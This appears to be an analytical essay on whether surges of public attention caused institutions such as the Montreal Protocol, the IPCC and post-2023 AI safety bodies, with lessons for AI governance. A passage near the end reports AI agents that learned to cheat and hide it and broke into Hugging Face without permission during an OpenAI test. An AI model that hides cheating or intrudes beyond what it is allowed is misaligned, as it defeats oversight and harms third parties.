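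The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists his four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. He has asked the British institute to draft technical standards for the negotiations, so a body that began as a taskforce in April 2023 may help write the first international rules on AI safety. The United States would have to agree to them, but Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

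## Whether the surges caused the institutions

Governments created most of these institutions after a surge of attention, so it is natural to conclude that they did so because of it. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for example, describes governments as "spurred on by the discovery" of the ozone hole when they agreed to limit CFCs. The argument has three premises:

1. Attention to the risk rose suddenly.
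2. Leaders acted because attention had risen.
3. Without the rise, the institution would not have come, or would have come later or weaker.

A surge was a cause of an institution if the institution would not have been created without it. If the institution would have been created anyway, but later or in a weaker form, the surge accelerated or strengthened it. If it would have been created anyway at about the same time and in much the same form, the two coincided.

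The second premise fails if leaders made the decision before attention rose. The third is harder to test, because nobody can rerun the ozone talks without the ozone hole. An event can also move leaders without any publicity, so evidence that an event led to an institution is not enough to show that attention did. For example, COVID-19 filled hospitals while it was filling newspapers, and health ministers would have known about the hospitals without the news coverage.

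### Three theories of what attention does

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed American officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He distinguished three "streams" that mostly run separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on for years, and politics, including elections and the national mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates attach their existing proposals to the current problem. If no proposal is ready, the chance passes. An institution that follows a surge should therefore resemble something specialists had drafted earlier.

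Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about "focusing events", sudden and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. He compared American policy debates after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers used congressional hearings to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so hearings after them dealt mostly with disaster relief. Nuclear power had organised supporters and opponents, and accidents renewed the argument between them. Birkland's theory predicts that attention will have the most effect where an organised community agrees on what to ask for.

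In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy is stable for long periods because a small circle of officials, firms and experts controls it. A burst of attention brings in outsiders, who create new agencies and rules that persist after the public has lost interest. Downs had already noted this persistence, but Baumgartner and Jones made it part of a general theory in which policy changes in jumps.

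| Theory | What turns attention into an institution | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon | A ready proposal and political will | An institution that nobody had proposed before the surge |
| Birkland | An organised community that agrees on a remedy | A strong institution without such a community |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Outsiders who gain influence during the burst | Bursts that regularly leave nothing behind |

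### Did the ozone hole change the ozone treaty?

The first premise is doubtful for ozone, since news coverage rose slowly. The discovery of the hole did not bring the treaty forward either. In March 1985, two months before the *Nature* paper, governments had asked UNEP to hold technical workshops and restart talks on a protocol, aiming to finish within two years. They took two and a half, so any effect of the discovery must have been on the strength of the Montreal Protocol.

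Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that the delegates had deliberately set the ozone hole aside. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the Senate that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Relying on it would have put the whole treaty at risk if the cause had turned out to be natural. The delegates instead used model forecasts of global ozone loss, which predicted none for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Benedick described the treaty as preventive action against "speculative future dangers" rather than a response to damage.

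Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, examined the records for *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) and found them consistent with this claim, but he gave more weight to expert assessment and industry. About 150 scientists from several countries had worked on a three-volume assessment published in 1986. Earlier assessments had usually come from a single country, so opponents could dismiss them as serving that country's interests. The joint report made this harder and narrowed the dispute to what governments should do about continued growth in CFCs.

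American industry changed its position in September 1986, three months before the formal negotiations began. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 companies, announced that it would accept international limits. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. The companies also had reason to fear purely American limits, because an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs. The lawsuit came before the ozone hole was known, but the announcement came ten months after *The New York Times* had printed NASA's map, so the hole could have influenced the companies even if it did not influence the negotiators.

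In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin disagreed with Benedick's account. She argued that the hole had created a sense of crisis that changed how delegates judged the risk, even though they kept the hole out of their official reasoning. The forecasts stayed the same, but delegates who knew that the models had missed a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica had less reason to trust those forecasts for the rest of the world. Litfin emphasised the role of "knowledge brokers", who carry findings from scientists to officials and choose how to present them.

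Robert Watson of NASA, who chaired the 1986 assessment, was the most important of these brokers. In October 1985 he showed the satellite maps to British scientists at the American embassy in London, and he later showed pictures of the hole to delegates at the negotiations. He recalled that the maps had particularly impressed the delegates from the European Community, which was the main opponent of cuts. Another participant compared the delegates to jurors, who have still heard a remark even if the judge strikes it from the record.

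*Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023) agrees with Litfin and argues that the images played a significant part in the result. Robert Reinstein, a member of Benedick's own delegation who negotiated the articles on controls and trade, also gives this view some support. He called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats.

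Most of Reinstein's story, however, is about trade, and the bargain he describes would have made sense even without an ozone hole. The European Community wanted to limit only the production of CFCs. It exported about 40 percent of its output, so it could have cut exports and continued to supply its own users. The United States wanted to limit consumption. Over dinner, Reinstein and a European official agreed that the treaty should limit both. Neither had the authority to propose this, so they persuaded a Swedish delegate to do it.

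All the witnesses have a stake in how the talks are remembered. Benedick's achievement looks greater if he persuaded governments to act on a theory, and Watson had chosen the images whose influence he described. Benedick's memory is also unreliable on some details, since he repeated in his testimony the story, which McPeters denied, that computers rejected the low satellite readings.

But Benedick and Litfin could both be right, because a delegate can leave a fact out of an argument and still be influenced by it. Neither account shows how deep the cuts would have been without the hole. Litfin's explanation requires only that delegates saw the maps, not that the public was paying attention. If she is right, the discovery probably strengthened the treaty, but the surge of attention may have added little.

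The case is clearer for the stricter schedule of 1990, which followed what Benedick called the "smoking gun" linking CFCs to the hole. The hole's discovery had led scientists to send expeditions to Antarctica, and the better evidence that resulted helped to strengthen the treaty. Public attention was also high, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

### Why governments wanted a climate panel

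The second premise fails for the IPCC. In *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, Agrawala (1997) traced the panel's origins to Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP. After the success of the Vienna Convention in 1985, Tolba wanted a similar treaty on climate and wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz to ask for action.

American agencies could not agree on a reply. The EPA and the State Department supported the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help resolve the disputed science first. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not written the Villach report. It had its own climate assessment under way and was competing for some of the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. They could all accept an intergovernmental panel because it involved officials, postponed costly decisions and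 kept a treaty possible.

The WMO's resolution on the panel dates from 1987, and on 25 March 1988 its secretary-general asked governments whether they wanted to join. Agrawala concludes that the hot summer of 1988 clearly "had no role" in the decision.

Governments also wanted more control over expert advice. An annotated bibliography from Open Philanthropy summarises one scholar's view that governments created the IPCC to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. Benedick's testimony supports this for the United States. When he recommended a climate panel in the summer of 1987, some officials who usually opposed environmental measures backed him because they expected more influence over the science. By then the WMO had already passed its resolution, so the IPCC cannot have originated with his proposal.

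Skodvin's *Origin and Design* considers control a likely American motive but also stresses credibility. Bert Bolin, the panel's first chairman, had argued that developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers took no part. The existing advisory group on greenhouse gases had only six members and no budget, and it did not report to governments. A state could therefore want a larger, official panel because it took climate change seriously. The evidence that a state wanted control is strongest for the United States, which chaired the IPCC's first working group on policy responses. American officials reportedly used that position to argue that further action was not urgent.

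The surge may have affected what the IPCC was asked to study. The 1987 resolution covered only the size, timing and effects of climate change. In the summer of 1988 the WMO and UNEP added possible responses, and that autumn Malta proposed at the UN General Assembly that the panel also consider elements of a treaty. The timing is consistent with the surge having had an effect, but a WMO official had already been pressing for a broad assessment.

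Attention probably did more for the framework convention of 1992. Agrawala argues that the science of climate change in 1985 was at least as strong as the science of ozone when governments signed the Vienna Convention. But no group of influential governments was pushing for a climate treaty, and any serious measures would affect the whole energy supply. Franz, who studied how climate change reached the international agenda, notes that advocates' proposals then coincided with extreme American weather and the success of the ozone talks. The IPCC also helped. Jean Ripert, who chaired the climate negotiations, said that taking part in the panel had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Governments had planned the panel before the surge, so part of the path to the convention did not depend on the surge.

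### Did nuclear winter help to reduce arsenals?

The surge of attention to nuclear winter left no permanent institution in the 1980s, but it may have influenced arms control. Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that knowing a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. Some nuclear winter scientists have argued that their work helped to bring about arms reductions or even end the Cold War. If they are right, the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles was partly a result of the surge.

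Scouras and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, found "no definitive evidence" that nuclear winter had significantly influenced arms reductions. They called claims about its role in ending the Cold War "particularly speculative". Leaders on both sides used nuclear winter to support policies they already favoured. Ronald Reagan cited it to justify his missile defence plan, and the Soviet government cited it to argue that even a limited nuclear war would be devastating.

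Leon Goure, an American political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that nuclear winter had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. But Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so Goure's testimony is weak evidence of Gorbachev's motives. Scouras and colleagues relied on public documents, so they could easily have missed what persuaded a Soviet leader in private.

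The terms of the 1987 treaty also give reason to doubt that nuclear winter caused it. The treaty abolished ground-launched missiles based on their range, regardless of how much smoke an attack with them would produce. The two countries kept tens of thousands of warheads, far above Sagan's threshold. Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to end the arms race. His statement is good evidence that he was thinking about nuclear winter, but weak evidence that he would have refused the treaty without that concern.

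### COVID-19 and the pandemics that people forgot

The pandemic was clearly a cause of the health institutions that followed it. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's 2019 warning had little effect, but after COVID-19 governments adopted some measures specialists had long wanted, as Kingdon would expect.

It is less clear how much public attention contributed beyond the effects of COVID-19 itself. The European Commission announced its plan for HERA in September 2020, six months after searches peaked, and most other decisions came later. By then the deaths and the economic damage gave governments enough reason to act.

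Earlier pandemics suggest, however, that large numbers of deaths lead to new institutions only if the pandemic also alarms people. The influenza pandemics that began in 1957 and 1968 each killed around a million people or more, but they disrupted daily life much less than COVID-19 did. Neither led to a treaty or an international fund against future pandemics. The comparison is loose, because COVID-19 killed several times as many people and governments had closed much of the world economy.

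### What officials said in 2023

Officials explained their decisions on AI while they were making them, so their accounts are less distorted by faulty memory than Gorbachev's or Benedick's. But they also had an audience to persuade, and a politician who quotes famous scientists may be either explaining a decision or making an earlier one look better.

In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, although the taskforce behind it was set up before the statement. His government announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, so he may already have been considering a summit. But his technology minister's Sputnik remark suggests that ChatGPT influenced the government, and there is no sign that it had planned the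 institute or the summit before ChatGPT appeared.

American officials described more mixed motives. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning. Reed said Biden also grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain was a rogue AI. The executive order covered fraud and discrimination as well as dangerous models, which fits this account. Some of the work, such as NIST's, had begun before the surge, but the duty to report on very large models is harder to imagine without it.

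The European Union would have adopted an AI law even without the surge. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on the law wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter, though not its more alarmist statements, and promised rules for very powerful AI. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning influenced legislators, but they were also responding to the technology. Talks on general-purpose models had begun before ChatGPT, so the surge probably made the law's rules for those models stricter and more detailed rather than creating them.

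### Cause, acceleration or coincidence?

| Decision | Most likely role of the surge | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Coincidence in its date; perhaps some acceleration in its strength | Moderate |
| Stricter CFC schedule, 1990 | Acceleration, together with new evidence | Moderate |
| Creation of the IPCC | Coincidence | High |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Acceleration | Moderate |
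| Nuclear arms reductions | Perhaps a minor influence | Low |
| Health institutions after COVID-19 | Caused by the disease; attention probably helped | High for the disease, low for attention |
| British AI institute and Bletchley summit | Cause | Fairly high |
| American reporting duty for large AI models | Cause | Moderate |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Acceleration | Fairly high |

Kingdon's theory fits most of these cases. Diplomats were already working on an ozone protocol, and the European Parliament already had an AI bill it could amend. Nuclear winter got attention, but there was no proposal that both supporters and opponents of large arsenals would accept. The British institute fits less well, because the government started with a taskforce meant partly to promote British AI and worked out the institute's purpose as it went along.

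Birkland's theory adds a reason for the failure over nuclear winter. The peace movement and the supporters of deterrence were both large and well organised, much as in his case of nuclear power. In the ozone negotiations, a community of scientists and officials largely agreed on the remedy, and by late 1986 American industry accepted limits too. In AI, a small group of specialists had worked on catastrophic risk for years and could supply staff as well as ideas. Paul Christiano, one of these specialists, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

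Baumgartner and Jones are right that a short burst of attention can leave something lasting, as the British institute shows. But their theory does not explain why the nuclear winter surge left nothing permanent, or why Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The IPCC has lasted since 1988, but governments had decided to create it before the burst began.

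## How far the earlier cases can guide expectations about AI

Most people who compare AI with an earlier danger already have a view of what governments should do, and they choose a danger that supports it. Their comparisons may still be right, but a handful of famous cases is a weak basis for a forecast.

### Who compares AI with what

Bill McKibben published *The End of Nature*, one of the first popular books about global warming, the year after Hansen testified. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. Gulf Times quoted him as saying that after the failure to heed early climate warnings, it would be "smart to actually think this one through". In a later essay, *A human environmentalism*, he still calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat, but he also wants to stop AI as far as that is still possible. His climate history is only partly right, because governments agreed on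 a climate convention within four years of Hansen's testimony, although they didn't cut emissions.

Hendrycks, who organised the statement, compared its signatories to the atomic scientists who had warned about the weapon they built. The comparison makes AI researchers sound credible, but the atomic scientists did not get what they asked for. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* reports that within days of Hiroshima the magazine's editor demanded international control of the bomb. By October 1945 the magazine considered world government unfeasible, because each side feared the other more than atomic destruction.

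Others want to copy an existing institution. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The same year Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman called for an "IPCC for AI". A body like the IPCC helps when governments lack agreed facts, while one like the IAEA is useful once they have agreed on rules and need inspectors. Governments have since set up two assessment bodies for AI but no inspectorate.

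The entrepreneur Matt Shumer opened a widely read warning about AI in 2026 by asking readers to think of February 2020, according to Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*. COVID-19 was then spreading while most people outside Asia carried on as usual. Doctors could estimate deaths from the growing number of cases because they already knew what an infection could do, but nobody can estimate the harm from AI's growing abilities in the same way.

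In November 2026 Hinton compared the break-in at Hugging Face to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. He expects a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, such as an AI attack on the power supply or an outage that stops the financial system for a week, and thinks such a disaster might finally make world leaders pay attention. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* adds that he wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that would make companies show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before they release it.

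AI companies fear such an event because it could turn the public against their product, as Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing for a first AI disaster and the strict limits that might follow.

Governments responded to Chernobyl by adopting two treaties within five months, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. But the Soviet government had admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A cyberattack leaves no fallout for other countries to detect, and governments could argue for months about who launched it and whether an AI system had acted on its own.

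### Is it the same false alarm again?

Critics use the climate comparison to dismiss warnings about AI. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had said climate change would extinguish the world, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* argues that activists predict a catastrophe, demand more government power, and set a new date when the old one passes. It also argues that no outcome can prove them wrong, because they claim to have prevented the catastrophe if nothing happens.

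It is fair to hold forecasters to their dates, but climate change is a poor example of a false alarm because the world has kept warming since 1988, as Hansen expected. The Dossier's evidence about AI concerns jobs. It cites studies that found no large rise in unemployment, which is irrelevant to whether people could lose control of a superintelligence.

In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) describes those who fear a climate catastrophe and those who fear an AI catastrophe as almost completely separate groups. McKibben belongs to both. Even if the groups were identical, their record on the climate would be evidence about their judgement, but not about AI.

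The critics are right, though, that it can be hard to tell whether a forecast of disaster failed because it was wrong or because people acted on it. Scientists can tell for ozone because they know how much chlorine each CFC releases and can calculate what would have happened without the treaty, but nobody can yet make that calculation for AI.

### What a comparison can establish

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and found that researchers mostly use the comparison in ways that do not require close similarity. The usual objection to the comparison is that the two technologies are too different, because AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and there has been no shared shock like Hiroshima.

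Some writers on AI borrow concepts from the Cold War, when each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, which was supposed to deter both. Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted this idea as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state holds back from a race to superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to secure American dominance. One of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that rivals will also reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Because governments once discussed giving up the bomb, people can also cite the plan to propose equally drastic measures for AI without sounding absurd.

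The earlier cases can't be used to forecast what will happen with AI. The Baruch Plan shows one way an agreement can fail, but not how likely an AI agreement is to fail that way. Hatz also notes that history cannot be rerun with one thing changed, and that a lesson from a single case may reflect chance. Her sample includes only works that draw lessons from the nuclear age, so it can't show how many researchers think drawing such lessons is pointless.

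### Six features compared

Comparing specific features is safer than comparing whole cases. The six features below all seem to have mattered in the ozone negotiations, so the selection favours ozone. The AI column describes late 2026, while the other columns describe the time of each surge.

| Feature | Nuclear winter | Ozone hole | Climate | COVID-19 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that can be measured | Warheads, but not future smoke | Ozone and CFC production | Temperature and carbon dioxide | Cases and deaths | Computing power and test scores, but not danger |
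| An agreed mechanism | In outline, but not its size | Not until 1987 | In outline | Yes, within weeks | No |
| Harm already seen | None | Ozone loss, little illness | Some warming | Illness and deaths | Fraud and break-ins, but no catastrophe |
| A substitute for the dangerous product | None agreed | For many uses | Too expensive for most uses | No product to replace | For some uses |
| Number of producers | Two countries with nearly all the warheads | A few large companies | Every country | None | A few companies for the most capable models |
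| Rivalry between great powers | Intense and military | Mostly over trade | Limited | Over blame and vaccines | Intense, between the United States and China |

Several entries for AI are open to dispute. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, and both Biden's order and the EU's AI Act set thresholds for it. But computing power is an input, like the amount of fuel in a city that might burn, whereas a reading in Dobson units measures the ozone loss itself. As methods improve, developers get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold fails to cover a growing number of dangerous models.

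Researchers also disagree about whether inspectors could monitor computing power. One study in Hatz's review argues that tracking the specialised chips would let them do so about as well as they monitored nuclear arms. Another points out that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive.

If production means training the most capable models, AI has few producers, as the CFC industry did, because very few companies can afford the training. But a finished model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it, which buyers of CFCs could not do with the chemicals. If a company publishes the model or a thief takes it, thousands of people can run it, and a treaty among the original producers will no longer control it.

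Substitutes are harder to find for AI than for CFCs. Refrigerator owners wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. People who buy AI agents want them to carry out long tasks without supervision, and the same ability makes them dangerous. Narrower programs could replace agents in some jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

The journalist Chico Harlan, in *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), makes a similar contrast with climate change. Solar power and electric cars are proven and widely available, while nobody has a solution to losing control of AI. Expected warming has also fallen, from about 4 °C in earlier projections to 2.6 °C under current policies. But solar power was far too expensive to replace coal in 1988, so part of the difference comes from the decades of work on climate change since then.

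Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, but the two countries later agreed on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1987 missile treaty while they were still rivals. One of the works Hatz reviewed attributes the 1968 treaty to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other and their shared wish to keep more countries from getting the bomb. China and the United States may come to see AI in a similar way, but their agreement to hold talks does not show that they already do.

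### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, the harms listed for AI would have been fraud, bias and cheating, which people commit or cause with it. By late 2026, companies and outside investigators had documented AI agents that broke into real organisations without permission.

In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmental alarm argue that this does not bring AI much closer to catastrophe. Every prominent incident, they write, involved models in training or in tests meant to push them to their limits. They compare these tests to flights of prototype aircraft. They also reject the idea that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded agents for cheating that went unnoticed, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured test environment,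 with its usual safeguards switched off.

This explanation is plausible but less reassuring than it sounds. A test aircraft is supposed to stay away from people who have not agreed to the risk, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The two critics themselves point out that software can do serious damage without a will of its own. They have also described step by step how an AI system can learn to act against its instructions, which the extinction statement of 2023 did not do.

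There is more evidence of harm from AI than in 2023, but still no agreed explanation of how harms such as a break-in would lead to a catastrophe. In a 2025 study, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to rule out ways AI could cause human extinction. They ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough extremely potent greenhouse gas to do so. The critics ask why an AI system capable of this could not also build more warheads.

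### The surges that people forgot

All five cases are famous, partly because they were large or had large consequences. Surges of attention that led to nothing are easier to forget, so a list of famous cases probably exaggerates how often action follows attention.

Lasting institutions followed three of the four earlier surges (ozone, climate and COVID-19), or 75 percent. If there were also 16 surges that people have since forgotten, and a lasting institution followed only one of them, the true share would be 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. The 16 forgotten surges are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real number.

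A researcher could avoid the problem by listing the cases before looking at what followed. For example, one could start with the 112 media storms that Boydstun and her colleagues found, select every one about a danger, and then check what governments did. Two less famous cases cannot replace such a list, but they can show how easily the pattern fails.

### A comet and an asteroid survey

In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter over about a week. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year earlier, so telescopes and television crews were ready. One impact left a dark mark about as wide as the Earth.

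A proposal was also ready, since in 1992 a NASA group had recommended a network of telescopes to find asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe. While the fragments were still hitting Jupiter, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to ask NASA for a plan to find most of these asteroids within ten years. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90 percent of them in a decade and opened an office to coordinate the search. Congress extended the search to objects of 140 metres or more in 2005, and NASA reached its original goal around 2010, a few years late.

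This fits Kingdon's account of a ready proposal meeting a sudden problem, but the comet may only have accelerated the survey. Four years passed before NASA set its goal. In March 1998 astronomers had briefly warned that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, and two Hollywood films about impacts came out that year.

The survey was also easy to support because it cost only a few million dollars a year at first and no industry had reason to object. The case shows that governments will pay for protection against a catastrophe nobody alive has experienced, at least when the protection is cheap. It gives little indication of whether they would restrict a profitable industry.

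### Grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler used the term "grey goo" in 1986 for tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they find until they have consumed all life. He imagined a machine that makes a copy every 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, the number of machines would double 36 times:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

The arithmetic was correct, but nobody knew how to build such a machine.

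The fear spread after April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine about self-copying machines. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002, and British newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. In July 2004 they reported finding no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned that tiny particles already in use might be toxic. A few weeks earlier, Drexler had written that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines.

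The fear of grey goo faded, and governments created no lasting institution to deal with it. AI differs in that the product exists and expert reviews have not settled the argument. But grey goo also had distinguished backers, a steep curve and a story about losing control. Warnings about AI share all these features, so none of them can show whether an alarm is justified. Joy's article on grey goo also warned about intelligent robots, and that fear came back.

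### Inferences that survive

Institutions followed four of the six earlier surges, counting the comet and grey goo. If the six were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 22 to 96 percent. They are not a random sample, so even this wide range may be wrong. The four also include cases where the surge did not cause the institution that followed, such as the IPCC.

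The table of features has a similar weakness. Six features that can each be present or absent allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, far more than the number of cases. The ozone negotiators had a measurable quantity, substitutes, few producers and little military rivalry all at once, so nobody can tell which of these they needed.

Claims about what is possible are better supported, because one case can be enough to prove them. Attention can surge before anyone has seen the harm, as it did over nuclear winter. Governments can turn a modest treaty into a strict one within three years, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. One case can also disprove a general rule. The pandemic treaty took longer than the ozone treaty, so worse damage does not always bring faster agreement.

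These cases are not enough to estimate the probability or date of an AI treaty. Hinton's forecast of a "Chernobyl" is easier to check because it has a deadline. If such a crisis happens by the end of 2027, people will also see whether governments respond as he expects, but that would be only one more case.
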